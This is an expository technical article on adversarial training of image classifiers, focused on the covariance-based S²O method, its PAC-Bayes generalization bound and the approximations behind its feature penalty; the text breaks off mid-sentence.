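# Second-Order Statistics in Adversarial Training

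## Adversarial training and what a covariance adds to it

Adversarial training trains a classifier to resist small, deliberate changes in its inputs. During training, an attack algorithm alters each example within fixed limits to raise the model's loss (a measure of how wrong a prediction is), and the model learns from the altered example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which can label photographs very accurately but still fail on altered copies, called adversarial examples, that look the same to a person.

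Several later methods add a term based on a covariance matrix to the training objective. A covariance matrix is a table of how much each of several quantities varies and which of them vary together. What such a term can contribute depends on the rest of the objective.

### The min-max objective

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the attacker can change the input, and its meaning depends on the norm used. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate can change by at most ε, while under the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change can be at most ε. A common setting for colour images is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, which allows each colour value to change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

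Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In the formula's inner maximization, the attacker takes an input x with label y and looks for the change δ, within the budget, that maximizes the loss L. The trainer then picks the weights θ that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. If the true worst-case loss is small for an input, no permitted change to that input will fool the model. But nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a deep network, so in practice training runs a particular attack on each batch and takes an ordinary gradient step at the altered inputs.

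Adversarial training makes networks only partly robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy against an iterative attack with full access to the network. Much of the shortfall is a failure to generalize. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports a network that, after 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, resisted attack on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. This 41-point difference is the robust generalization gap. The paper notes that the corresponding gap in ordinary training stays below 10 points.

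### The standard attacks, defences and tests

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to approximate the inner maximization. It starts from a random point within the budget, then repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a small step that raises the loss, and projects the result back inside the budget if it has left. PGD-20 runs 20 of these iterations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one step, so it needs less computation but is a weaker attack. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

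TRADES, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), changes the training objective. The paper splits the error under attack into natural error (inputs the model gets wrong anyway) and boundary error (inputs it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary). TRADES accordingly minimizes the ordinary loss on clean inputs plus a penalty on the difference between the model's predictions for an input and for its attacked copy. Implementations commonly measure that difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. A coefficient sets how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Accuracy and robustness can conflict badly. In the paper's toy problem, the classifier with no natural error fails on every input under attack, while one that always gives the same answer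 is wrong half the time with or without an attacker.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the inputs. At each training step, it first finds adversarial inputs, then shifts the weights in the direction that most raises the loss on the whole batch, limiting the shift in each layer to a small fraction of the norm of that layer's weights. It computes the training gradient at the shifted weights, then removes the shift. AWP aims for a model whose loss changes little when its weights move, because *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* links such flatness to a smaller robust generalization gap. Flatness alone did not ensure the highest robust accuracy on test data, however. Among the methods compared in that paper, early stopping gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap, but another method was the most accurate.

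Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead the attacker, making the model look more robust than it is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one in part. They judged that Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training did not rely on it. Their useful warning signs include a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, and an attack without gradients that beats one with them. A single gradient is unreliable when a model behaves randomly, so attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws.

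AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020) built it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because plain PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's robustness. If a network is extremely confident in the right class, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and PGD cannot make progress. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant would restore the gradient without changing any of its decisions. AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of which uses a loss unaffected by such rescaling. The other two attacks are FAB, which also uses gradients, and Square Attack, which only queries the model. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy below the reported figure in all but two cases, and by more than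 10% for 13 of them. Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used such attacks to circumvent thirteen published defences, even though almost all of the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks. They argue that the process can't be automated, because attacking each defence requires its own loss function and tuning. They also observed that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, which is an important finding for methods that add a term to adversarial training.

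### Three meanings of "second-order"

SORA, SOAR and S²O are three methods for training robust classifiers. Each has "second-order" in its name, and each means something different by it.

In optimization, a first-order method uses gradients, and a second-order method also uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. Stochastic gradient descent and PGD are first-order methods, while Newton's method is second-order. Computing the Hessian takes a lot of computation and memory because it is so large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the Hessian of the loss with respect to one image has more than nine million entries. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes computing the Hessian as prohibitive for large problems. It instead infers the curvature from two gradients that training already computes,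 and uses that curvature to set the attack's step size.

A second usage comes from Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near an input:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian, both with respect to the input. The term in g is the first-order term and the term in H the second-order one. With the first-order term alone, the worst case within an ℓ∞ budget has a simple answer: the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. The second-order term corrects for curvature, and some methods penalize it during training, among them SOAR, from Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, and the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. The Hessian figures in both usages, but here it describes the loss,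 whereas in optimization it helps to choose a step.

The statistical meaning involves no derivatives at all. First-order statistics are means. Second-order statistics are variances and covariances, which anyone can compute from a table of numbers without a loss function in sight. A covariance matrix holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else, and rescaling it so that every diagonal entry is 1 gives the correlation matrix. (Averaging a vector times its own transpose, without first subtracting the mean, gives the second-moment matrix, which equals the covariance matrix only when the mean is zero.)

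S²O, short for Second-Order Statistics Optimization, belongs to this last group. *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2022) introduced it and distinguishes it from methods based on Taylor expansions and Hessians. The paper calls S²O a "drastically different view" of adversarial training, which is true of the theory but less so of the procedure, since both the attack and the training still follow gradients. The extended version, *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), gives the new training gradient as the old one plus a multiple of the gradient of a penalty. The objective now includes information about how quantities vary together.

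The use of covariance and the use of curvature overlap somewhat. Jin and colleagues invert an approximate Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, but they use this curvature only to estimate a covariance.

### Why means are not enough

A small model shows what a covariance can add. Suppose a classifier computes its score by adding two features, each with a weight of 1, and a disturbance shifts each feature by a random amount with mean zero and variance 1. The average change in the score is zero however the two shifts are related, so it gives no information about their covariance.

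Suppose a model's score is the sum of two features whose shifts each have variance 1. The variance of the score is the sum of these variances plus twice the covariance of the shifts. If the shifts are uncorrelated, it is 1 + 1 = 2. If their correlation is 0.9, it is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. The variance of the score nearly doubles, even though each feature is as stable as before, because correlated shifts tend to reinforce each other, while uncorrelated shifts cancel about half the time.

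Suppose the score is 3 units above the threshold at which the classifier's prediction changes, and the shifts follow a normal distribution. The score falls below the threshold, causing an error, about 1.7% of the time if the shifts are uncorrelated and about 6.2% of the time if their correlation is 0.9.

Whether a correlation hurts depends on the weights that multiply the features, so training should not necessarily remove it. If the second feature has a weight of −1 instead, the same correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance of the score to 0.2, because the shifts cancel almost completely.

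A deeper difficulty is that an attacker chooses shifts rather than drawing them at random. An attacker who can move each feature by up to 1 will lower both by 1 and change the score by 2, whatever the correlation. A covariance describes how features move together on average, over the data or over random draws, while robust accuracy depends on the worst move within the budget. The two may still be connected. In a deep network the attacker controls the pixels directly but the features only indirectly, so a strong correlation between two feature shifts may mean that the same change in pixels moves both. But this connection needs an argument or an experiment, because improving a covariance does not by itself improve the worst case.

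### Where researchers have taken the covariance

A covariance can enter adversarial training in four main places. The weights are the least obvious, since a trained network has one fixed set of weights and a single point has no covariance. Jin and colleagues therefore treat the weights as random, with small perturbations around their trained values. They designed S²O to lower the correlations among those perturbations.

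A classifier outputs a score for every class, and over a batch of images some of these scores rise and fall together. A method can compute the covariance of the scores on clean images and on attacked ones, and penalize the model for any difference between the two.

The input perturbations also have a covariance. An attack produces one perturbation δ for each image, and the covariance of these perturbations over many images shows which pixels tend to change together.

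In the fourth case, injected feature noise, the designer partly chooses the covariance. Some defences add random noise to the features inside the network, and the designer can allow the noise to be correlated across features or have the correlation learned during training. If the noise stays on after training, the network gives slightly different scores each time it is run on the same image, so a fair attack on it has to use EOT.

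## S²O: the generalization bound that motivates it

Jin and colleagues motivate S²O with a generalization bound, an upper limit on the robust generalization gap. The bound grows when the random perturbations around the trained weights are correlated, so they conclude that training should reduce the correlations. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes, a branch of learning theory that combines the prior and posterior distributions of Bayesian statistics with "probably approximately correct" guarantees, which hold with high probability over the choice of training data.

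### How a PAC-Bayes bound works

The analyst starts with a prior P, a probability distribution over the network's weights that must not depend on the training data. Training then produces weights w, and the analyst chooses another distribution, the posterior Q, which may depend on the data. Q is usually a normal distribution with its mean at w, so drawing a network from Q means adding a random perturbation u to the trained weights. For m training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − η:

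$$\mathbb{E}_u[L(w+u)] \le \mathbb{E}_u[\hat L(w+u)] + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2m}{\eta}\big)}{m-1}}$$

L is the error rate on new data, and L̂ is the error rate on the training data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If the posterior and prior are identical, the data have had no influence on the choice of network, so little overfitting is possible. A posterior far from the prior may reflect chance features of the training set, so L and L̂ can differ more.

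This inequality concerns randomly perturbed networks, but in practice people use the single network with weights w. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2018) gave a version for that single network. It requires that, with probability at least one half, the perturbation changes every class score by less than γ/4 on every permitted input. Then

$$L_0(w) \le \hat L_\gamma(w) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{6m}{\eta}}{m-1}}$$

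Here L₀ is the ordinary error rate on new data. The training term L̂_γ is stricter because it counts an example as an error unless the correct class outscores every other class by more than the margin γ. The random perturbation is used only in the proof, and the classifier stays deterministic.

If the perturbation's standard deviation σ is large and the prior is equally wide, the trained weights lie relatively close to the prior's centre, so the divergence is small. But if σ is too large, the perturbation changes the scores too much and the inequality no longer applies. The proof therefore uses the largest σ for which the inequality still applies.

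An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the square-root term is below 1 only if the divergence is less than about 3,100.

### Earlier bounds, with independent perturbations

Neyshabur and colleagues gave every weight an independent perturbation with the same variance, so the prior was N(0, σ²I) and the posterior N(w, σ²I). They considered a network of n layers with at most h units each and ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), on inputs of length at most B. Leaving out a logarithmic term, the difference between test and training error is then at most of the order of

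$$\sqrt{\frac{B^2 n^2 h\ln(nh)\,\Phi}{\gamma^2 m}},\qquad \Phi=\prod_{l}\|W_l\|_2^2\;\sum_{l}\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}$$

where W_l is the weight matrix of layer l. The spectral norm ‖W_l‖₂ is the most that the layer can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm ‖W_l‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ, the spectral complexity, is large if the layers together can greatly amplify a small change.

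An attacker complicates the proof, because the worst input for the network with weights w is generally not the worst input for the network with weights w + u. Both the weights and the input change at once. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2019) handled this by assuming that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input always has length at least κ. For a one-step gradient attack, their bound multiplies Φ by (1 + C)², where

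$$C=\frac{\epsilon}{\kappa}\Big(\prod_{l}\|W_l\|_2\Big)\sum_{l}\prod_{j\le l}\|W_j\|_2$$

This factor can be very large. With five layers of spectral norm 2 and κ equal to ε, C is 32 × 62 = 1,984, and Φ is multiplied by almost four million. The assumption is also doubtful, because Croce and Hein found vanishing gradients in very confident networks. The bound grows without limit as κ approaches zero.

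Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, removed the assumption by comparing the worst-case margins of two networks. The less robust network has its lowest margin at some input within the budget, and the other network's lowest margin can't be higher than its margin at that same input. The two lowest margins therefore differ by no more than the two networks' margins at that input, a difference that an ordinary weight-perturbation bound already limits. The resulting bound is that of Neyshabur and colleagues with B + ε in place of B. It covers the strongest attack within the budget, whereas Farnia and colleagues needed a separate bound for each attack algorithm.

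### How correlation enters the divergence

Jin and colleagues let the perturbations be correlated, which makes the posterior N(w, σ²R). The weight correlation matrix R has 1s on its diagonal, so every weight's perturbation still has variance σ². They allow correlations among weights in the same layer and assume none between layers.

Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, give the divergence for a general covariance σ²R and the prior N(0, σ²I):

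$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\tfrac12\Big(\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}+\mathrm{Tr}(R)-\ln\det R-N\Big)$$

N is the number of weights. The trace of a matrix, Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, so it equals N for a correlation matrix and the two terms cancel:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}-\tfrac12\ln\det R$$

For two weights with correlation r, the determinant is 1 − r². The new term, −½ ln(1 − r²), is 0 for independent perturbations, about 0.14 at r = ±0.5 and about 0.83 at r = ±0.9.

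The determinant measures volume. Independent perturbations of two weights spread over a circle. Correlation turns the circle into an ellipse, which at r = 0.9 has 44% of the circle's area. The posterior then covers a smaller region, so its divergence from the round prior is larger.

With many weights, the cost becomes substantial. A layer that connects 100 units to 100 units has 10,000 weights. If every pair of perturbations has a correlation of 0.5, the determinant term is about 3,460, which on its own exceeds the 3,100 that an informative bound for CIFAR-10 would allow. (The 2026 proof omits the factor ½ in front of the logarithm, which does no harm because it only makes the bound larger.)

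### How correlation limits the size of the perturbation

Correlation also affects σ. Write the perturbation of layer l as a matrix U_l of the same shape as the layer's weights. How much this perturbation can change the network's output depends on the spectral norm of U_l. Correlated entries can raise this norm by reinforcing each other, like the feature shifts in the earlier two-feature model. Jin and colleagues capture this with two smaller matrices:

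$$R_l^c=\frac{\mathbb{E}(U_l^\top U_l)}{\sigma^2},\qquad R_l^r=\frac{\mathbb{E}(U_lU_l^\top)}{\sigma^2}$$

They call these the correlation matrices of the columns and rows of U_l, though for a layer with h inputs and h outputs the diagonal entries are h rather than 1. An off-diagonal entry of R_l^c adds up the correlations between two columns, row by row, and R_l^r does the same for two rows. Correlations between weights that share neither a row nor a column affect only the determinant. With probability at least one half,

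$$\|U_l\|_2\le c\Big(\|R_l^c\|_2^{1/2}+\|R_l^r\|_2^{1/2}\Big)\sigma$$

Jin and colleagues call c a universal constant, but in their proof it grows slowly with the number of layers and units.

If the perturbations are independent in the same layer, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, both matrices have spectral norm 100, whose square root is 10. If every correlation is 0.5, both spectral norms are 5,050, whose square root is about 71. To keep the change in the output within the margin, σ has to be about seven times smaller, which makes the first term of the divergence, ‖w‖²/(2σ²), about 50 times larger.

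### The 2026 theorem

Putting the pieces together, Jin and colleagues obtain the following theorem for fully connected ReLU networks. With probability at least 1 − η over the training set,

$$L_0^{adv}\le \hat L_\gamma^{adv}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2c^2\,\Phi_R-\sum_l\ln\det R_l+\ln\frac{nm}{\eta}}{\gamma^2m}}\right)$$

$$\Phi_R=\Phi\,\Big(\sum_l\big(\|R_l^c\|_2^{1/2}+\|R_l^r\|_2^{1/2}\big)\Big)^2$$

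In words, the robust error on new data is at most the robust margin error on the training data plus an allowance for overfitting. The allowance grows if the layers can amplify changes more, if the weight perturbations reinforce each other more, or if the determinant of their correlation matrix is smaller. It shrinks with more training data or a larger margin. The O notation omits constants that don't depend on the network.

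The 2022 bound already had both kinds of correlation term. Jin and colleagues built it on the analysis of Farnia and colleagues, so it also contained κ and a factor specific to each attack. The 2026 theorem instead builds on the analysis of Xiao and colleagues, which removes the assumption about gradients and covers the worst attack within the budget. The improvement comes entirely from the treatment of the attacker, since the correlation terms are essentially unchanged.

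One step in the proof is incomplete. The prior depends on R through σ, so estimating R from the trained network makes the prior depend on the training data. A PAC-Bayes prior must be independent of that data. Neyshabur and colleagues solved the same problem for the weight norms by proving the bound for a grid of fixed values, which adds a small logarithmic term. Jin and colleagues reuse this grid for the weights but have none for R. Adding one would probably repair the proof with little increase in the bound, because the sum of square roots in Φ_R lies between 2n√h and 2nh for layers of width h.

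The theorem also covers simpler networks than the experiments do. Jin and colleagues test S²O mainly on residual networks, in which each block adds its input to its output, and also on vision transformers. Xiao and colleagues extend their own bound to a simplified residual network by adding 1 to each spectral norm. The S²O bound could probably be extended to that network in a similar way, but the extension would not cover transformers.

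### Combining clean and adversarial correlations

Adversarial training often uses both clean and attacked images, and the estimated correlations may differ between them. Jin and colleagues therefore define a perturbation u_x for clean data and u_x′ for adversarial data, with correlation matrices R_x and R_x′. They combine them with an unknown weight q between 0 and 1:

$$u=q\,u_x+(1-q)\,u_{x'},\qquad R=q\,R_x+(1-q)\,R_{x'}$$

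These two equations are inconsistent. If the two perturbations are independent, their weighted sum has covariance σ²(q²R_x + (1 − q)²R_x′). At q = ½, each weight's perturbation would have half the variance that the formula for R implies. Correlation between u_x and u_x′ could account for the missing variance only if they were the same random variable, and then there would be nothing to combine.

The formula for R describes a mixture, in which the analyst draws u_x with probability q and u_x′ otherwise. But a mixture of two different normal distributions is not normal, and the divergence formula above requires a normal posterior. The simplest fix is to drop the weighted sum and define u directly as normal with covariance σ²R. The analyst may choose any posterior, so the later steps still follow.

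In those steps, Jin and colleagues remove the unknown q by taking the worst case over the two matrices. They bound the determinant of R from below using only the smallest and largest eigenvalues found in either matrix. Suppose two weights have a correlation of 0.5 on clean data and 0.9 on adversarial data. At q = ½, the combined correlation is 0.7 and the divergence term is 0.34, but the worst-case version gives 0.83, as if the correlation were 0.9 on both kinds of data. If either matrix has a zero eigenvalue, this version of the bound is infinite.

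### The mismatch between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

The theorem limits the attacker in the ℓ2 norm, whereas most of the experiments use ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255. However, Xiao and colleagues note that their proof also covers other norms if we measure B and ε in the new norm and multiply B + ε by a factor that depends on the input's dimension. For ℓ∞, that factor is the square root of the number of input values, about 55 for CIFAR-10. The same substitution should work in the S²O bound, which uses the same lemma.

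With pixel values between 0 and 1, a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of at most about 55.4. Jin and colleagues use an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, which makes B + ε about 55.9. The corresponding factor for the ℓ∞ budget is about 57.2, so switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ raises this part of the bound by only 2%.

Without an attacker the factor is 55.4, so the standard ℓ∞ attack directly raises the bound by only about 3%. That is too little to explain why robust generalization gaps in practice are several times larger than ordinary ones. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the spectral complexity Φ accounts for much of the difference. They found that Φ is significantly larger after adversarial training than after standard training on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Correlations among the weights could also contribute, but the theorem doesn't establish that they do.

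### Does reducing correlations tighten the bound?

The main objection is that R describes the perturbation u, which the analyst adds for the proof and which the trained network doesn't have. In the 2022 paper, Jin and colleagues point out that the inequality holds for any prior and posterior, and that the choice affects only how tight it is. Yet they describe independence as an unrealistic assumption about weights. In the proof, independence is a choice that implies nothing about how real weights behave.

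Moreover, the bound is tightest under independence (R = I). A correlation matrix has a determinant of at most 1, with equality only when R = I, so any correlation raises the determinant term. The spectral norms of R_l^c and R_l^r are also smallest when R = I, because for a layer with h inputs and h outputs, each matrix has h eigenvalues that add up to h², so the largest is at least h. Setting R = I recovers the bound of Xiao and colleagues up to constants. For any trained network, that older bound is therefore at least as tight as the new one, whatever correlations S²O would estimate. Reducing those correlations brings the new bound closer to the older one, which the network already satisfied.

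Jin and colleagues estimate R from how the loss curves around the trained weights, so it describes something real about the network. High correlations might be a symptom of poor generalization, but the theorem does not imply this, and experiments would have to test it.

Yi and colleagues, three of whom also worked on S²O, later treated R explicitly as something to optimize. Their analysis concerns ordinary generalization rather than robustness to attack. They no longer require equal variances, and they add a sensitivity matrix A, chosen so that the length of Au limits how much a perturbation u can change the network's output. They then look for the covariance that minimizes

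$$k\,\mathrm{Tr}(ARA^\top)+\mathrm{Tr}(R)-\ln\det R$$

where k depends on the size of the weights and on the margin. The solution, R = (I + kAᵀA)⁻¹, assigns less variance to the directions in which the output is sensitive.

This solution can include correlations. Suppose that the output depends only on the sum of two weights, and set k = 1 with every entry of AᵀA equal to 1. Independent perturbations with variance 1 give the expression a value of 4. Reducing both variances to ½ lowers it to 3.39, the minimum for independent perturbations. The optimal covariance has variances of ⅔ and a correlation of −0.5, and lowers the expression to 3.10. Negatively correlated perturbations change the sum less than independent ones do, so their variances can be larger. The aim in this framework is to match the perturbations to the network's sensitivity, and removing every correlation would make the bound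 worse.

### Whether the bound is informative

Bounds in this family are far too large to predict a network's error. Xiao and colleagues report values above 10⁹ for VGG networks (a family of convolutional image classifiers) on CIFAR-10. Since the allowance for overfitting shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, bringing such a value down to 1 would take roughly 10¹⁸ times as much data. Xiao and colleagues call the size of norm-based bounds an open problem, both with and without attackers. The S²O bound doesn't solve it, because correlations only add to the existing terms.

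At this scale the determinant term hardly affects the bound, so almost all of the effect of correlation would come through σ. In the formula for a single network, a gap of 10⁹ with 50,000 training images corresponds to a divergence of about 3 × 10²¹, while the determinant term for the 100-by-100 layer was 3,460.

More useful bounds exist in other settings. Xiao and colleagues cite work by Mustafa and colleagues that gives bounds below 1 for stochastic neural networks, whose weights remain random at prediction time. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives PAC-Bayes bounds under attack that follow the errors observed in experiments, but mainly for linear regression. Neither result makes the S²O bound informative for a large deterministic classifier.

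A very loose bound could still help in choosing between training methods if it rose and fell with the test error. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because a bound can fall from two billion to one billion while the test error rises. In the 2022 paper, Jin and colleagues also say their advice applies only if the other quantities in the bound stay constant, but adding a penalty changes the weights, which can change Φ and the training error. Reducing the gap between training and test accuracy isn't a reliable guide either, since the penalty strength that gave the smallest robust generalization gap in the 2026 experiments did not give the highest robust accuracy.

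## S²O: from the bound to a penalty on features

The correlation terms in the bound are far too large to compute at every training step. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 units has a million weights, so its correlation matrix R has a trillion entries, which take several terabytes to store. Jin and colleagues therefore simplify the terms through a series of approximations. The resulting penalty measures how much the features entering the network's last layer overlap, and it contains no weights.

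### Replacing the determinant with a sum of squares

For each layer, the bound contains the log-determinant of R and the spectral norms of the two smaller matrices, R^c and R^r. Jin and colleagues replace all of these with the squared Frobenius norm of R:

$$\|R\|_F^2 = N+\sum_{i\ne j} r_{ij}^2$$

N is the number of weights and r_ij is the correlation between the perturbations of weights i and j. When every correlation is zero, the norm reaches its minimum, N, and the bound is tightest. For small correlations, the norm closely follows the determinant because −ln det R is about half the sum of the squared correlations. With two weights and a correlation of 0.5, the exact value is 0.29 and the approximation gives 0.25. At a correlation of 0.9, the values are 1.66 and 0.81, so the Frobenius norm understates strong correlations.

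The squared Frobenius norm also doesn't depend on the signs of the correlations. If three weights have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the determinant of R is 0.5. If the correlations are all −0.5, the determinant is zero and the bound is infinite. The squared norm is 4.5 in both cases.

Jin and colleagues support this step with a proof for a special case and with simulations. The proof assumes that every off-diagonal entry of R equals the same number r. The squared norm is then N + N(N − 1)r², so lowering it brings r closer to zero. The determinant is

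$$\det R=(1-r)^{N-1}\big(1+(N-1)r\big)$$

which peaks at r = 0 and falls as r moves away in either direction. The spectral norms of R^c and R^r rise as r moves away from zero. The argument is correct, but a single number describes the whole matrix here, so the same proof would justify almost any other measure of correlation. It also says little about negative correlations, because a correlation shared by all pairs can't be lower than −1/(N − 1). With 5,120 weights, that limit is about −0.0002.

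The simulations used 10,000 random correlation matrices of size 9 × 9 and another 10,000 of size 16 × 16, the sizes of R for layers with three and four units on each side. The relationships from the proof still held approximately in these simulations. The matrices for real layers are far larger, and training gives them a structure that random matrices lack.

### Estimating R from the curvature of the loss

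Computing the Frobenius norm still requires R, which training does not produce. Jin and colleagues estimate it with the Laplace approximation, a standard method in Bayesian statistics that replaces a posterior distribution with a normal distribution centred on its peak. The normal distribution's covariance is the inverse of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, averaged over the data. The posterior is therefore narrow in directions where changing the weights raises the loss steeply, and wide where the loss is flat.

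A flat direction in the loss that involves several weights produces a correlation between them. Suppose two features almost always take the same value. Raising the weight on one and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount hardly changes the score, so the loss is flat in that direction. The Laplace approximation then gives the two weights a strong negative correlation. We can therefore use correlations between features to infer correlations between weights.

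The approximation assumes that the weights are at a peak of the posterior, where the gradient is zero, but during training they aren't. Away from a peak, the Hessian of a deep network can have negative eigenvalues, and then its inverse isn't a covariance matrix. Jin and colleagues also apply the approximation to both clean and attacked images, although weights trained on attacked images don't minimize the loss on clean ones.

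Jin and colleagues also simplify here, keeping the correlations between weights but ignoring the differences in their variance. The Laplace approximation gives each weight its own variance, while the bound assumes the same variance σ² for all of them.

### Splitting the Hessian into two factors

For a single input, the Hessian of a fully connected layer splits exactly into two smaller matrices:

$$H_l = \big(a\,a^\top\big)\otimes \mathcal{H},\qquad \mathcal{H}=\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial h\,\partial h}$$

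Here a is the vector of features entering the layer, h is the layer's output before the activation function, and ℓ is the loss. The Kronecker product, ⊗, replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. Botev, Ritter and Barber developed this approach in 2017 for second-order optimization and applied it to the Laplace approximation a year later.

The exact split doesn't survive averaging over many inputs, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Jin and colleagues use the product of the averages anyway:

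$$\mathbb{E}[H_l]^{-1}\approx \mathbb{E}[a\,a^\top]^{-1}\otimes \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{H}]^{-1}$$

For the layer with 1,000 units on each side, this needs two matrices of a million entries each instead of one with a trillion.

This step assumes that the features and the curvature are independent, as Jin and colleagues state in the 2022 paper. That is doubtful for a trained classifier, because an image with strong features often gets a confident prediction, and the loss has little curvature where the model is confident. For example, a layer might have one feature whose square is 4 on half the images, where the curvature is 0.1, and 1 on the other half, where the curvature is also 1. The average of the product is then 0.7, but the product of the averages is 1.375, almost twice as large.

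### Dropping one factor and all but one layer

Let A be the inverse of the feature factor, rescaled so that every diagonal entry is 1, and let B be the same for the curvature factor. Each entry of R is then an entry of A times an entry of B, so the squared norms multiply:

$$\|R\|_F^2=\sum_{i,j,k,l}A_{ij}^2B_{kl}^2=\|A\|_F^2\,\|B\|_F^2$$

Jin and colleagues penalize only the norm of A, which lowers the norm of R unless the norm of B rises enough to offset it. For example, if the squared norm of A falls by 20% and that of B rises by 25%, the norm of R doesn't change.

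S²O also applies the penalty only at the last layer to save computation. In ResNet-18, the smaller of the two main residual networks used, that layer connects 512 features to the class scores. With ten classes, it has 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. The penalty therefore omits the correlations in every other layer, which the bound includes.

Using only the last layer makes the earlier shortcuts less necessary. The full R for 5,120 weights has about 26 million entries and takes about 100 megabytes to store, although inverting a matrix of that size at every step would still be slow. The curvature factor needs no further differentiation because, with the usual cross-entropy loss and predicted probabilities p, it is diag(p) − pp^T.

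Keeping that factor would raise a different problem, because the curvature factor has no inverse. Adding the same number to all ten class scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal. But if the constant is small compared with the curvature, the flat direction dominates the inverse. Every entry of B is then close to 1, and the squared norm of B is close to 100, the maximum for ten classes (the minimum is 10). How close depends on the curvature, which changes with the model's confidence. B can therefore change a lot during training, and nothing in the penalty controls it.

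The features entering the last layer don't depend on that layer's weights. With the attacked images held fixed, as is usual in the training step, the gradient of the penalty with respect to those weights is therefore zero, even though the penalty is meant to reduce the correlations among them. The penalty instead changes the earlier layers, which produce the features. Jin and colleagues make this switch openly in their 2022 derivation, where they approximate a gradient with respect to one layer's weights by a gradient with respect to the previous layer's weights.

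They also checked the outcome with an estimate of R that doesn't use the Hessian. They trained a fully trained network for another 50 epochs (passes through the data) with a very low learning rate and random noise on the weights. This gave them 50 sets of weights whose loss on CIFAR-10 stayed within 0.05 of the original, and they computed the correlations across these sets. S²O lowered the spectral norms and raised the determinant under both this estimate and the Laplace approximation. This is useful evidence that the penalty affects the weight correlations despite all the shortcuts, but it covers only some of the weights. Also, 50 samples can't give a nonzero determinant for more than 50 weights without further correction.

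### What the penalty measures

Write J for the original adversarial training objective. S²O minimizes

$$J+\alpha\big(\|A_x\|_F^2+\|A_{x'}\|_F^2\big)$$

where A_x comes from clean inputs and A_x′ from adversarial ones. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty. Jin and colleagues use 0.3 in most experiments and 0.1 for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They call the average of aa^T a covariance, but it is the second-moment matrix, since nobody subtracts the mean. The two differ here because features that have passed through a ReLU are never negative and so have positive means.

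The inverse makes a large difference to what the penalty rewards. Take three features with mean zero, variance 1 and correlations of 0.5 between every pair. The second-moment matrix is then the same as the correlation matrix C:

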